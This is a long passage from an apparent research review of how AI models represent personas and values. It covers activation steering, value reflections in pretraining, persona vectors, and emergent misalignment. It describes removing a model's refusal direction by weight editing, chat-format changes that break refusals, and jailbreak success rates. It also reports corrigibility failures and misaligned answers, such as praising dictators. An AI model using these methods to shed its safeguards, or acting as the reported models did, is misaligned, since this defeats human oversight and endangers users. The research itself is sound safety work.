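Steering shows that the models use this direction. When prompted to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made the models more theatrical or mystical.

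Steering can also hold a model in the role. *Activation capping* sets a floor τ for an activation's score along the axis and corrects only activations that fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

In the two-number toy model from the first section, let v = (0.6, 0.8) be the axis and 5 the floor. An activation of (2, 2) scores 2.8, which is 2.2 below the floor, so capping adds 2.2v to give (3.32, 3.76), which scores 5. Capping leaves activations that score above 5 unchanged. On prompts that cast the model as a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

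To find out how much of the axis comes from pretraining, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer their base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" to continue. When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", they used more words such as "friendly" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits from helpful *human* characters in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI are added during post-training.

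This complicates the hypothesis, because if the assistant is at first a helpful human, text about counsellors and consultants may shape it as much as text about robots does. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some causal support for this idea. Fine-tuning on stories about human characters transferred their traits to the Assistant, including arbitrary habits such as mentioning bees. However, the steering results do not show that base models lack a link between assistants and AI, because the openings did not mention AI, and a base model that continues "My job is to" will usually write as a person.

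Lu and colleagues also passed the finished Gemma model's role-play responses through its base version and found nearly the same main directions of variation. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters. It does not show that the base model has a default character, because the responses were already written in the voices of characters such as a pirate or a consultant. Glandorf, Medina Moreira and colleagues (2026) found that directions for individual traits form very early in pretraining (covered in a later section).

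One direction cannot capture the whole role. Lu and colleagues note that parts of it may be represented nonlinearly or stored in the weights without appearing in the activations they measured. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study the Assistant and describes its identity as multifaceted. The study found that a model playing another character shares features with the Assistant, and that the Assistant can return partway through the role-play.

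### Robots, ghosts and the word "I"

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, provides the most direct evidence that ideas from stories about AI reach a model's picture of itself. The researchers asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?" and listed the most active sparse-autoencoder features, excluding those also active for a question about the weather. The list included features for robots, AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, employees in service jobs, a speaker's use of words such as "I" and "me", and ghosts and souls.

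The researchers trained the autoencoder on text like the pretraining data, with no conversations in the assistant's format. The features they found therefore also respond to ordinary text, which makes it plausible that changing such text in the pretraining data would change which features the model uses when someone asks about the model itself. But the model may use a feature for dangerous AI to explain, for example, that its training is meant to make it harmless, so an active feature of this kind is not evidence of a dangerous aim.

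The senses also overlap. One feature seemed to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant. Suppressing it made the model answer "Who are you?" with "a person who is here to help you" instead of an AI created by Anthropic. The feature's label does not describe this effect very well, since the model still offered help but no longer claimed to be an AI.

True self-reference seems to depend on the assistant role. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the finished Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero that it had written the human ones. Earlier work found that base models cannot recognise their own text this way.

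However, the model does not strictly recognise its own authorship. It attributed the base model's summaries to itself with similar confidence. Of the summaries the finished model wrote in character, it identified the librarian's as its own (0.89) but not the pirate's (0.05). Across 22 characters, the further a character's average activation was from the Assistant's, the less often the model identified that character's text as its own (r = −0.88). G. therefore describes the ability as recognising the Assistant, though the evidence is correlational and does not identify the mechanism.

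### What the released models could show

These studies compare characters within finished models, or a base model with its finished version. None of them changed the text about AI in the training data and then measured the effect on the activations. Researchers could do this with fairly little compute by using the models that Tice and colleagues released, since the pretraining is already done.

The first step would be to train probes to distinguish AIs that behave well from AIs that behave badly in third-person stories with new plots and writers. If OpenAI's salience explanation is right, the distinction should be clearer in both models trained on synthetic documents than in the unfiltered model, whichever option the AIs in those documents chose. A second set of probes, trained on stories about human employees, would show whether the change is specific to AI or applies to wrongdoing in general.

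The next step would be to extract an Assistant Axis from each model after post-training and measure its cosine similarity with the direction for badly behaved AI. If misalignment is self-fulfilling, the two should be closer in the unfiltered model than in the model given aligned stories. To test whether this similarity affects the models' answers, researchers would also have to remove the bad-AI direction while each model answers the two-choice questions. If expectations about AI cause the misaligned choices, removing the direction should reduce those choices most in the unfiltered model, and should have less effect when the same dilemmas are put to a human character.

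## First-person value reflections inserted throughout pretraining

The stories in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AI systems from the outside, and the model starts to speak as an AI system only in post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead inserted a short first-person comment in the assistant's voice into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment judges the preceding text against a written constitution. Models trained on these comments from the start later made different choices in moral dilemmas than models trained on the same comments only at the end. The evidence for this is almost entirely behavioural.

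The method is based on a hypothesis called the persona selection model. According to this hypothesis, a model learns to imitate many speakers during pretraining, and post-training assembles the assistant from these speakers rather than creating it from nothing. Minder and colleagues define a *persona* as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who wants an assistant with a particular persona should make sure the pretraining corpus includes text written in that persona.

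### A comment in the assistant's voice

The corpus was a sample of 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Minder and colleagues scored each document with the classifier built for SafeLM, which runs from 0 (safe) to 5. They selected every document that scored 3 or more, and an equal amount of lower-scoring text so that the persona would not appear only beside harmful material. The selection came to 51.4 million documents. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then read each document up to a random point and wrote a reflection on it. Its instructions included the constitution, which has 35 articles on subjects such as privacy, deception and the concentration of power.

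An invented reflection on the earlier forum post about letting the air out of a neighbour's tyres might be: "Letting down his tyres could leave this neighbour driving on a flat without knowing it, and I don't think a parking spot justifies that (2.1, 4.4)." The numbers refer to the articles on physical safety and on fairness. A reflection on a recipe would be one short sentence noting that nothing is at stake. Reflections average 53 tokens, so they make up only about 0.55% of the training text.

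A special token comes before each reflection, and the same token later opens the assistant's replies in chat. The model learns to predict the words of the reflection but not the token itself. Training therefore pushes the model to detect harm by having it predict the reflection's content, whereas SafeLM had the model predict a harm tag.

The model can use the preceding text to predict a reflection, but it cannot use the reflection to predict the rest of the document. Predicting the reflection well therefore requires activations over the ordinary text that already carry information about what is wrong with that text. Because a reflection can appear at almost any point, the model needs this information throughout the document. This is a good reason to expect a clearer representation of harm. The team's preliminary post (2026), also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gives a similar argument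 for random placement. The only test so far is behavioural, and its results are mixed. In small models, moving every reflection to the end of its document clearly lowered scores on questions about the constitution but slightly improved choices in dilemmas.

The classifier was imprecise. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score 975 documents that the classifier had given the top score of 5. Claude confirmed that score for 2.7% of them and rated 61% as 0 or 1. This probably matters little for the reflections, because the model writing them could recognize harmless text. It matters more for the filtered control below, which lost much harmless text.

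### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Version | Pretraining |
|---|---|
| Plain | The unaltered corpus |
| Filtered | The same corpus, but with no training on documents that scored 3 or more |
| Early | Reflections throughout |
| Late | The plain corpus, then all the reflections in a final stage |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, then all of them again in the final stage |

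The final stage replaces the last tenth of the training schedule, in which the learning rate falls to zero. The researchers show the model the selected documents again, now with their reflections, and train it only on the reflections. The early and late versions therefore learn from exactly the same tokens, a control that Sam and colleagues' timing study lacked. One remaining difference is that the late stage took nearly three times as many training steps as the stage it replaced, because the researchers did not pack several short documents into one sequence.

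All five versions then went through the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations, 10% of which had prompts about safety. The model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers, in the same voice and with the same citations. Even the plain version learned from answers based on the constitution, so the comparison measures what the pretraining reflections add to this SFT.

### Constitution questions, dilemmas and jailbreaks

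The first test has 678 questions, each with four actions, one of which complies with the constitution, so guessing would score 25%. The model does not see the constitution. After SFT, the early version chose the compliant action on 66.7% of questions and the plain version on 55.2%.

The second test uses moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep their treatment. The score is how often the model chooses an action labelled as risky, which here means hiding the results. Minder and colleagues rechecked the dataset's labels, found that only 42.8% were clearly correct, and dropped the other dilemmas. The early version chose risky actions 18 percentage points less often than the plain version. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels.

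The two early versions also favoured truthfulness and justice most across the dilemmas, while the other three favoured learning and creativity. Where the constitution seems to rank one value above another, the two early versions agreed with its ranking for 75% and 65% of pairs, compared with 28–32% for the other three. With only 16 values to rank, none of these percentages differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

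The gains on dilemmas had one worrying exception, *corrigibility failures*, in which an AI resists human attempts to change its behaviour or goals. The plain version did best on these, perhaps partly because the constitution deals with how people should treat one another and has no article about an AI accepting correction.

The third test measured attack success on eight sets of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of five responses complied. All three versions with reflections had lower attack success rates than the plain and filtered ones. The late version did at least as well as the early one, and the version with both had a rate of 12%. None of the three refused noticeably more harmless requests.

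Minder and colleagues had run the same comparison on a smaller model with less data. The early version's lead over the late one changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |
| Hardest third of the constitution questions | About 7 | 14 |
| All constitution questions | About 9 | Similar |
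| Attack success | None | None |

This growth is encouraging, but two scales are too few to establish a trend, and the larger run increased both the model's size and its data. The five versions are also not all independent runs. The version with both early and late reflections continues from a checkpoint of the early version, and the late version continues from the plain one. The comparison of early with late therefore depends on only two long pretraining runs at each scale. The reported confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between random seeds. That variation could explain the 4-point gap at the smaller scale, but probably not the 19-point gap.

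### Why the first person matters

Further experiments with the smaller model changed one feature of the reflections at a time. Replacing them with neutral summaries of the documents lowered scores on the constitution questions nearly to the plain version's, so the gain does not come merely from adding clean synthetic text. Third-person reflections did little better than summaries, though they made the same points and cited the same articles as the first-person ones. This fits the idea that the model learns the values as those of a particular speaker, the one whose words follow the assistant token.

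In the SafeLM experiments, training on harmful passages might have made models better at writing them. In another variant relevant to this concern, Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents as context for the reflections but did not train the model to predict the documents. This removed most of the benefit on constitution questions. Learning to predict harmful text seems to have helped the model learn from the comments on it, perhaps because a model that has never learned how such text continues has a poorer representation of what the comments are about. These differences are small, however. At this scale, the plain version scored 26% on the constitution questions and the early version scored 37%.

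### Binding the persona to the assistant

At the end of pretraining, before SFT, the early and plain versions behaved almost identically. They scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference that chance could explain, and were 2.8 points apart on the dilemmas. After both versions went through the same SFT, the gaps grew to 11.5 points on the constitution questions and 18.2 points on the dilemmas.

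Two models with nearly the same behaviour thus responded very differently to the same training. Rosati and colleagues proved with tiny models that this can happen. Here, the different responses suggest that the reflections had changed something inside the network that the base model's answers barely revealed. A less interesting explanation is that the test missed a difference in behaviour, because the researchers gave the base models the questions as plain text, while the persona had always spoken after the assistant token. Asking the base model the same questions after that token might have shown a larger gap before any SFT.

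Minder and colleagues use the term *persona binding* for how post-training attaches the assistant to the persona from pretraining. Binding depends on the post-training data. When they kept the prompts but used the answers from the original datasets, the early version lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. With those answers, attack success for the version with both early and late reflections was 39%, compared with 12% after the matching SFT.

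The importance of the assistant token is less clear. In the preliminary post, which used the smaller model, SFT with a different token removed the benefit against jailbreaks, while SFT with the same token cut attack success by about 60% relative to the baseline. In the full study, matching the token had only a small effect, and matching the answers produced the gain on dilemmas. The two studies used different models and test sets, so the token may matter more for refusals than for choices in dilemmas.

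The experiments also don't show which similarities between the reflections and the SFT answers matter. The same generator wrote both, so they share phrasing and a habit of citing articles as well as values. To separate these, one could have another model write answers that express the same values in a different style, and have the original generator write answers in its usual style on topics with no moral content. If the persona depends on the shared values, the first set should preserve more of the advantage than the second.

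A second experiment tested whether the assistant could use something it had learned only in pretraining. The researchers removed every SFT answer that cited a particular article, trained the model on the rest, and gave it prompts that called for that article. Across five articles, the early version cited the missing article on average 21% as often as it did after the full SFT. It never cited the article on democratic norms, which had been rare in the pretraining reflections.

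The plain version never cited a missing article, but it had no way to learn that the article existed. The comparison therefore shows that knowledge of the constitution carried over from the reflections to the assistant, which is notable because the persona had never held a conversation before SFT. It is weaker evidence about values, since Baines and colleagues' ship-routing models kept describing and endorsing their charter while their decisions put profit above it.

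### After chemistry training

Minder and colleagues next trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. Scores on the constitution questions and the dilemmas fell for every version, but both early versions kept their lead.

Refusals were much less durable. Attack success on plain harmful requests from one of the jailbreak sets rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early versions had no clear advantage. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT (5% of the chemistry set) brought attack success back to about 2% in every version and restored most of what the models had lost on the other two tests. A developer who wants to keep a model safe can easily add these examples, but someone trying to remove its safeguards would leave them out.

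SafeLM had kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on mathematics, probably because its pretraining corpus included refusal dialogues. The reflections describe what is wrong with a text but contain no refusals, so these models learned to refuse only during SFT. In the smaller model, the researchers tried reflections that gave reasons for refusing. These improved its choices in dilemmas but made it easier to jailbreak, and the researchers did not report how further training affected it.

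The chemistry training also made the models worse at answering in multiple-choice format. In the early version, the total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 because the model had started to answer in prose. The researchers therefore had the models complete the phrase "The best course of action is option". Several other phrasings gave similar scores, so the wording probably did not cause the result.

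### What "deep" means here

Only one experiment involves the models' activations. In it, Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction, which governs whether a model declines a request. They found this direction by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless prompts from the average on 128 harmful ones, then edited the weights so that no layer could write along it. Refusals fell sharply in every version. Scores on the constitution questions and the dilemmas also fell, but the early versions still scored higher. General ability changed by at most 3 points.

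Minder and colleagues conclude that values sit deeper than refusals. The comparison favours values because the edit was designed to remove refusals. The researchers tested several layers and chose the one whose direction best removed refusals while leaving harmless answers coherent. A comparable attack on values would remove a direction computed from answers that follow the constitution and answers that violate it.

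In a second, less targeted disturbance, the researchers replaced the chat format at test time with a plain transcript labelled "User" and "Assistant". Refusals again broke down, while the value scores hardly changed. This is better evidence that refusals are less durable than values, but the tests also differ. To score well on jailbreaks, a model has to write a whole response that does not help the attacker, while on the other two tests it only has to give the right option a higher probability than the other options. A preference between options could survive a disturbance that changes the model's free-form answers.

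The paper's claims about depth therefore rest on behavioural evidence. It reports no probe accuracy, no cosine similarities between directions and no comparison of activations between the early and late versions. Some of the same researchers had already tracked directions for character traits through another model's pretraining (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*), but the new paper does not apply that method to its own models.

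### Does a sharper representation make a better target?

The versions with reflections lost the most resistance to jailbreaks when the researchers removed the refusal direction. Minder and colleagues cite the *alignment paradox*, an idea two of them had published earlier, as a possible explanation. It holds that the better a model separates harmful from harmless behaviour, the more precisely someone can locate that separation and exploit it. If this is right, the interventions that give the cleanest probe results would also leave a model most vulnerable to anyone who can edit its weights.

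The size of the loss is weak evidence that these versions represented harm more sharply, because they started with lower attack success rates and so could lose more. In a hypothetical example where the edit raises every model's attack success to 80%, a model that started at 10% loses 70 points and one that started at 30% loses 50, however sharp their representations are. The preliminary post describes the smaller early version as the most susceptible to the edit. This is somewhat stronger evidence, but it still doesn't measure how sharply the model represented harm.

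Another difficulty for the conjecture is that changing the chat format also hurt the versions with reflections the most, even though it removed no direction. A fragile link between the chat format and the persona would explain that result, and perhaps both, without any change in how sharply the models represent harm.

Work on SafeLM's recipe also provides evidence against the conjecture. Harm tags made harmful text easier for probes to separate, yet in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, adding them to rewriting helped models withstand a similar edit. These findings suggest that a sharper representation need not be easier to exploit, and that how easy it is to exploit may depend on whether refusals rely on one direction or several. They do not refute the conjecture, because they come from different sets of models. A fairly direct test would measure the separation along the refusal direction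 in all five versions, then remove further directions one at a time and record attack success after each removal.

### Early or late? Three studies compared

Minder and colleagues found that starting early gave a large advantage on dilemmas but none on jailbreaks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding stories about well-behaved AIs late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start depended on how they generated text from the model. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies added, how much they added, and what they measured.

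| | Minder and colleagues | *Alignment Pretraining* | Sam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | First-person reflections | Stories about well-behaved AIs | Rewritten text and refusals, with or without harm tags |
| Largest model | 3 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Latest version tested | Final stage only | Last 1% of training | Last 40% of training |
| Equal amounts early and late? | Yes | No, about ten times more in the early version | No, more in the early versions |
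| Harmful requests | Late at least as good | Not the main measure | Start at 20% or 60% often best with ordinary decoding |
| Choices in dilemmas | Early much better | Early slightly better | Not tested |
| Activations | Not compared | Not measured | Early start separates harm more cleanly |

"Late" means very different things in these studies. In Sam and colleagues' latest start, the model still had 240 billion tokens of training on the altered corpus ahead of it, whereas *Alignment Pretraining*, in its latest version, added 500 million tokens of stories at the end.

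Neither study found that starting at the first token of pretraining made models clearly better at resisting harmful requests under ordinary decoding. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that SFT then teaches. However, Sam and colleagues' models complied with more harmless requests the earlier the interventions began.

The jailbreak result also depends on the choice of attacks. The preliminary post reported that the early version was safer than the late one on five sets of attacks, with overlapping confidence intervals. With eight sets, the late version was as good or slightly better. Two of the eight hardly ever succeeded against any 3-billion-parameter version (under 1% of prompts on average), while the strongest succeeded on 45%, so a few strong attacks largely determine the average.

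The results on dilemmas are harder to reconcile. After post-training, the models in *Alignment Pretraining* chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time with stories throughout and 15.2% with stories only in the last 1% of training. This 2-point gap is much smaller than the 19-point gap Minder and colleagues found. The comparison also favours the models trained with stories throughout, because they had seen about ten times as many. Before post-training, adding the stories later had changed the models' choices more.

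Model size cannot explain the difference if the early advantage keeps growing with size, as Minder and colleagues' results at two sizes suggest. The advantage would then have been larger in the 6.9-billion-parameter models of *Alignment Pretraining*, but it was smaller.

The kind of data is a better explanation. Tice and colleagues' stories show an AI facing the same choices as the test questions and taking the aligned option. A model can probably learn that quickly, and recent examples should help most. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages and never show an AI deciding anything. The model has to generalise much further to get from disapproving of a forum post to reporting a fabricated drug trial, and practice across hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text may make that possible. On this view, adding text late in training is enough when it resembles the situation that matters,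 and adding it early helps most when nobody can foresee the situation.

Post-training may also explain part of the difference. The early version's advantage on dilemmas appeared only when SFT matched the reflections. *Alignment Pretraining* used a standard open post-training mixture whose safety examples mostly concern misuse rather than an AI's own conduct, so an early advantage could exist in those models without showing in their answers. Giving the released models new SFT in which an assistant reasons like the AIs in the stories would test this without new pretraining.

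The effect of timing on representations is still unknown, because the amount of added text could explain Sam and colleagues' probe results. The early and late models trained on reflections had identical training tokens, and EPFL DLAB, the laboratory behind the study, has released them with all their pretraining checkpoints. If the same probes distinguish harm better in the early model than in the late one, the amount of text cannot explain the difference.

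## Character traits traced from the first checkpoints to the finished assistant

Minder and colleagues compared how early and late training affect behaviour, which cannot show when a model starts to represent a character trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead used activations to track four traits through the ordinary pretraining and post-training of an open model. The first usable activation directions for these traits appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, and early directions could still steer the finished assistant. Other researchers have asked whether harmful fine-tuning works through similar directions.

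### Extracting a persona vector

A *persona vector* is a direction associated with a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding these directions in models that already follow instructions. One system prompt tells the model to show the trait, and another tells it to show the opposite. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two remaining sets of answers. The toy example in the first section used the same calculation, but here the model being studied writes the examples.

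Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them text to continue. Each prompt describes a man called Alex as either cruel or kind, for example, and then breaks off in a sentence about what he would do if he found a neighbour's lost wallet. To steer, they changed each activation h at the chosen layer to

h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where v is the persona vector and μ is the average length of the activations at that layer. The coefficient c therefore sets the push as a fraction of a normal activation. Without this scaling, checkpoints would be hard to compare, because activations vary substantially in size over pretraining. The steering effect is the rise in the trait score, out of 100, on a separate set of prompts.

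### Four traits in OLMo-3-7B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a newer member of the OLMo family, for four traits: malice (which the paper calls "evil"), sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The 0.22% figure is for the traits that appeared first. Steering towards malice reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The directions may exist before the method can find them, because it needs a checkpoint that can write coherent text in character.

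Checkpoints generally became better at writing in character as pretraining went on, but their trait vectors did not become correspondingly stronger. Some vectors from checkpoints that could rarely express a trait steered as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

The directions kept changing after they first appeared, mostly early in pretraining. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable vectors and the final ones was only about 0.3. The malicious text included four kinds of harm: as a means to an end, out of wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common as the malice vector developed.

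### How a vector can point elsewhere and still work

A cosine of 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) is well above chance, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 (1/√4,096). This comparison slightly overstates the agreement, since real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions and unrelated concepts often have a cosine above 0.016.

If both vectors have length 1, the early one splits into two parts at right angles:

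early vector = 0.3 × final vector + 0.95 × remainder

Moving the activation ten units along the early vector therefore moves it three units along the final one. If the rest of the movement has no effect on the later layers, the early vector works like the final vector at 30% strength. This fits the finding that vectors from later checkpoints generally steered the finished assistant more strongly. Part of the rest may be noise. When few continuations pass the filter, their average is imprecise, and errors spread over thousands of dimensions lower the cosine without steering the model in a consistent direction.

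The remainder could also carry some of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice vectors from the final base model using three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised malice scores by 10 to 13 points on average. Malice seems to occupy several overlapping directions, and an early vector may include some that the final one mostly lacks. Steering with the remainder alone would help decide between these explanations.

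### From base model to assistant

OLMo's developers post-trained the model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from the base checkpoints to steer the model after each stage. SFT weakened only the steering towards impoliteness, probably because the example answers used in SFT are polite. DPO weakened the steering towards malice and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further. The vectors still worked on the finished assistant, but they changed its output less.

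Steering towards malice had a stronger effect after SFT. The researchers attribute this to the vector being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions, but that cannot explain the tests in which the vector came from a base checkpoint. The change in prompts alone could also raise the score, since the base model continued sentences about Alex while the later models answered in chat format.

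Most of the findings held in Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with a different corpus and training recipe. Its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors, and post-training weakened steering less overall. Malice was the exception, since vectors for it taken before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The claim that early directions survive post-training is therefore least secure for malice, the trait that matters most for safety.

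### The corpus never changed

Each model was trained on only one corpus, so the study shows when these directions form but not which text forms them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice appears early because it is simple and common online, but they did not count examples of it or train a model without them.

They also argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages. The low cosine is a reason for caution about emphasizing the earliest stages. An early vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the final one accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the final vector's squared length. Unless noise explains most of the difference between them, the final direction mostly formed later, so later text could matter more than the text that first produced a usable vector.

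### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend partly on what the code implies about its author. Later studies produced the same broad misbehaviour by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

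There are two main explanations for why training a model on a narrow harmful task also changes its behaviour elsewhere. The first is that the training data is evidence about who is speaking, so a model that learns to give reckless medical advice also becomes more likely to speak as a reckless person on other subjects. The second is that weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to alter unrelated behaviour. Only the first explanation requires the model to represent a reckless speaker before the harmful training begins.

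### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for this representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished assistant. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker.

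Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. Together, the four directions span a *subspace*, which contains every combination of them. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Nadaf fixed the shared subspace in advance and then tested what happened with and without it:

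| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the subspace removed from activations throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace removed instead | 27.5% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, subspace added to activations | Up to 45.4% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, random vector added | 0% |

This is good causal evidence that harmful fine-tuning can work through a representation the model already has. When the subspace was removed only after fine-tuning, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so the final behaviour may also depend on other mechanisms.

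Removing the subspace may have produced the perfect score in the second row by preventing the model from playing any bad character, since the model did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either. Nadaf could not rule out this less impressive explanation. The random subspace is a weak control for general damage because, although it had the same number of dimensions, it did not necessarily carry as much of the model's activity. The removed subspace also overlapped with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.57), but taking the shared part out of the subspace first did not change the result.

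After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, so the original contrast between the two did not appear in its behaviour. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step, when insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than educational code did, but harmless chat data moved it further still. The case for a pre-existing subspace is therefore stronger than the case that fine-tuning selects it by inferring intent.

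Because the subspace came from a finished assistant, either pretraining or post-training could have produced it. The early malice vectors in OLMo make pretraining a plausible source, but nobody has traced this subspace through the base model's checkpoints.

### From features back to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of pretraining text that could have produced this representation. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful or harmless advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after training on the harmful advice. These included features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to "jailbreak" a model (get around its restrictions). Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.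 Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

They then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the features that caused misalignment. The top pages included fan-site descriptions of villains, accounts of coercion, and sarcastic opinion posts. This correlation is weak evidence of where the features came from, because a page about a villain will activate a villain feature whether or not such pages helped to form it. The models' own training corpora are not public, so the pages came from Dolma 3 instead.

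Fine-tuning on the top pages did not reproduce emergent misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into prompts and responses but kept the human writing, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When a language model wrote new prompts and responses on the same themes, the misalignment rate for Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. New pairs based on random pages led to 4.0% misaligned answers under the same settings. Both the themes and the form of the text therefore contribute.

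Vetter and colleagues offer one interpretation similar to persona binding, in which the synthetic pairs may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant rather than teach a new one. They could not afford to test where the character came from, which would require adding or removing the pages during pretraining or midtraining.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the hypothesis behind the value reflections in the previous section to emergent misalignment. If the Assistant is a character selected from those learned in pretraining, each later training example is evidence about what that character is like. Someone who slips a vulnerability into code without being asked may be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general.

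The account also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing it on request shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns acting rather than bullying.

The evidence from models' internals that character traits persist from pretraining is fairly good. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, which means many features carry over. One feature that controls emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Post-training creates some new features, but they made up under 1% of the total in one study.

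Marks and colleagues themselves report behaviour that is harder to explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. When heads meant the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The coin flip is in the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own turn. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters the model writes, but leave open whether the network itself has preferences.

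### One malicious persona, or several?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that test questions closer to the harmful training examples in the original model's activations drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Averaging questions in small groups and reporting the best layer probably inflated this figure, but the same procedure gave only −0.07 before fine-tuning. The result suggests that harmful fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to a malicious character, since the subject of a question should then matter little.

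Prompting a model to be evil gave an average correlation of −0.08, which Li, Dai and colleagues take as evidence that fine-tuning does something different. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, prompting therefore produced much the same pattern as fine-tuning (−0.65).

Li, Dai and colleagues' results on directions are a stronger challenge. In OLMo, the misalignment directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf found close agreement between three misaligned models, but all three had been trained on bad advice,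 and Li, Dai and colleagues also found agreement between models trained that way.

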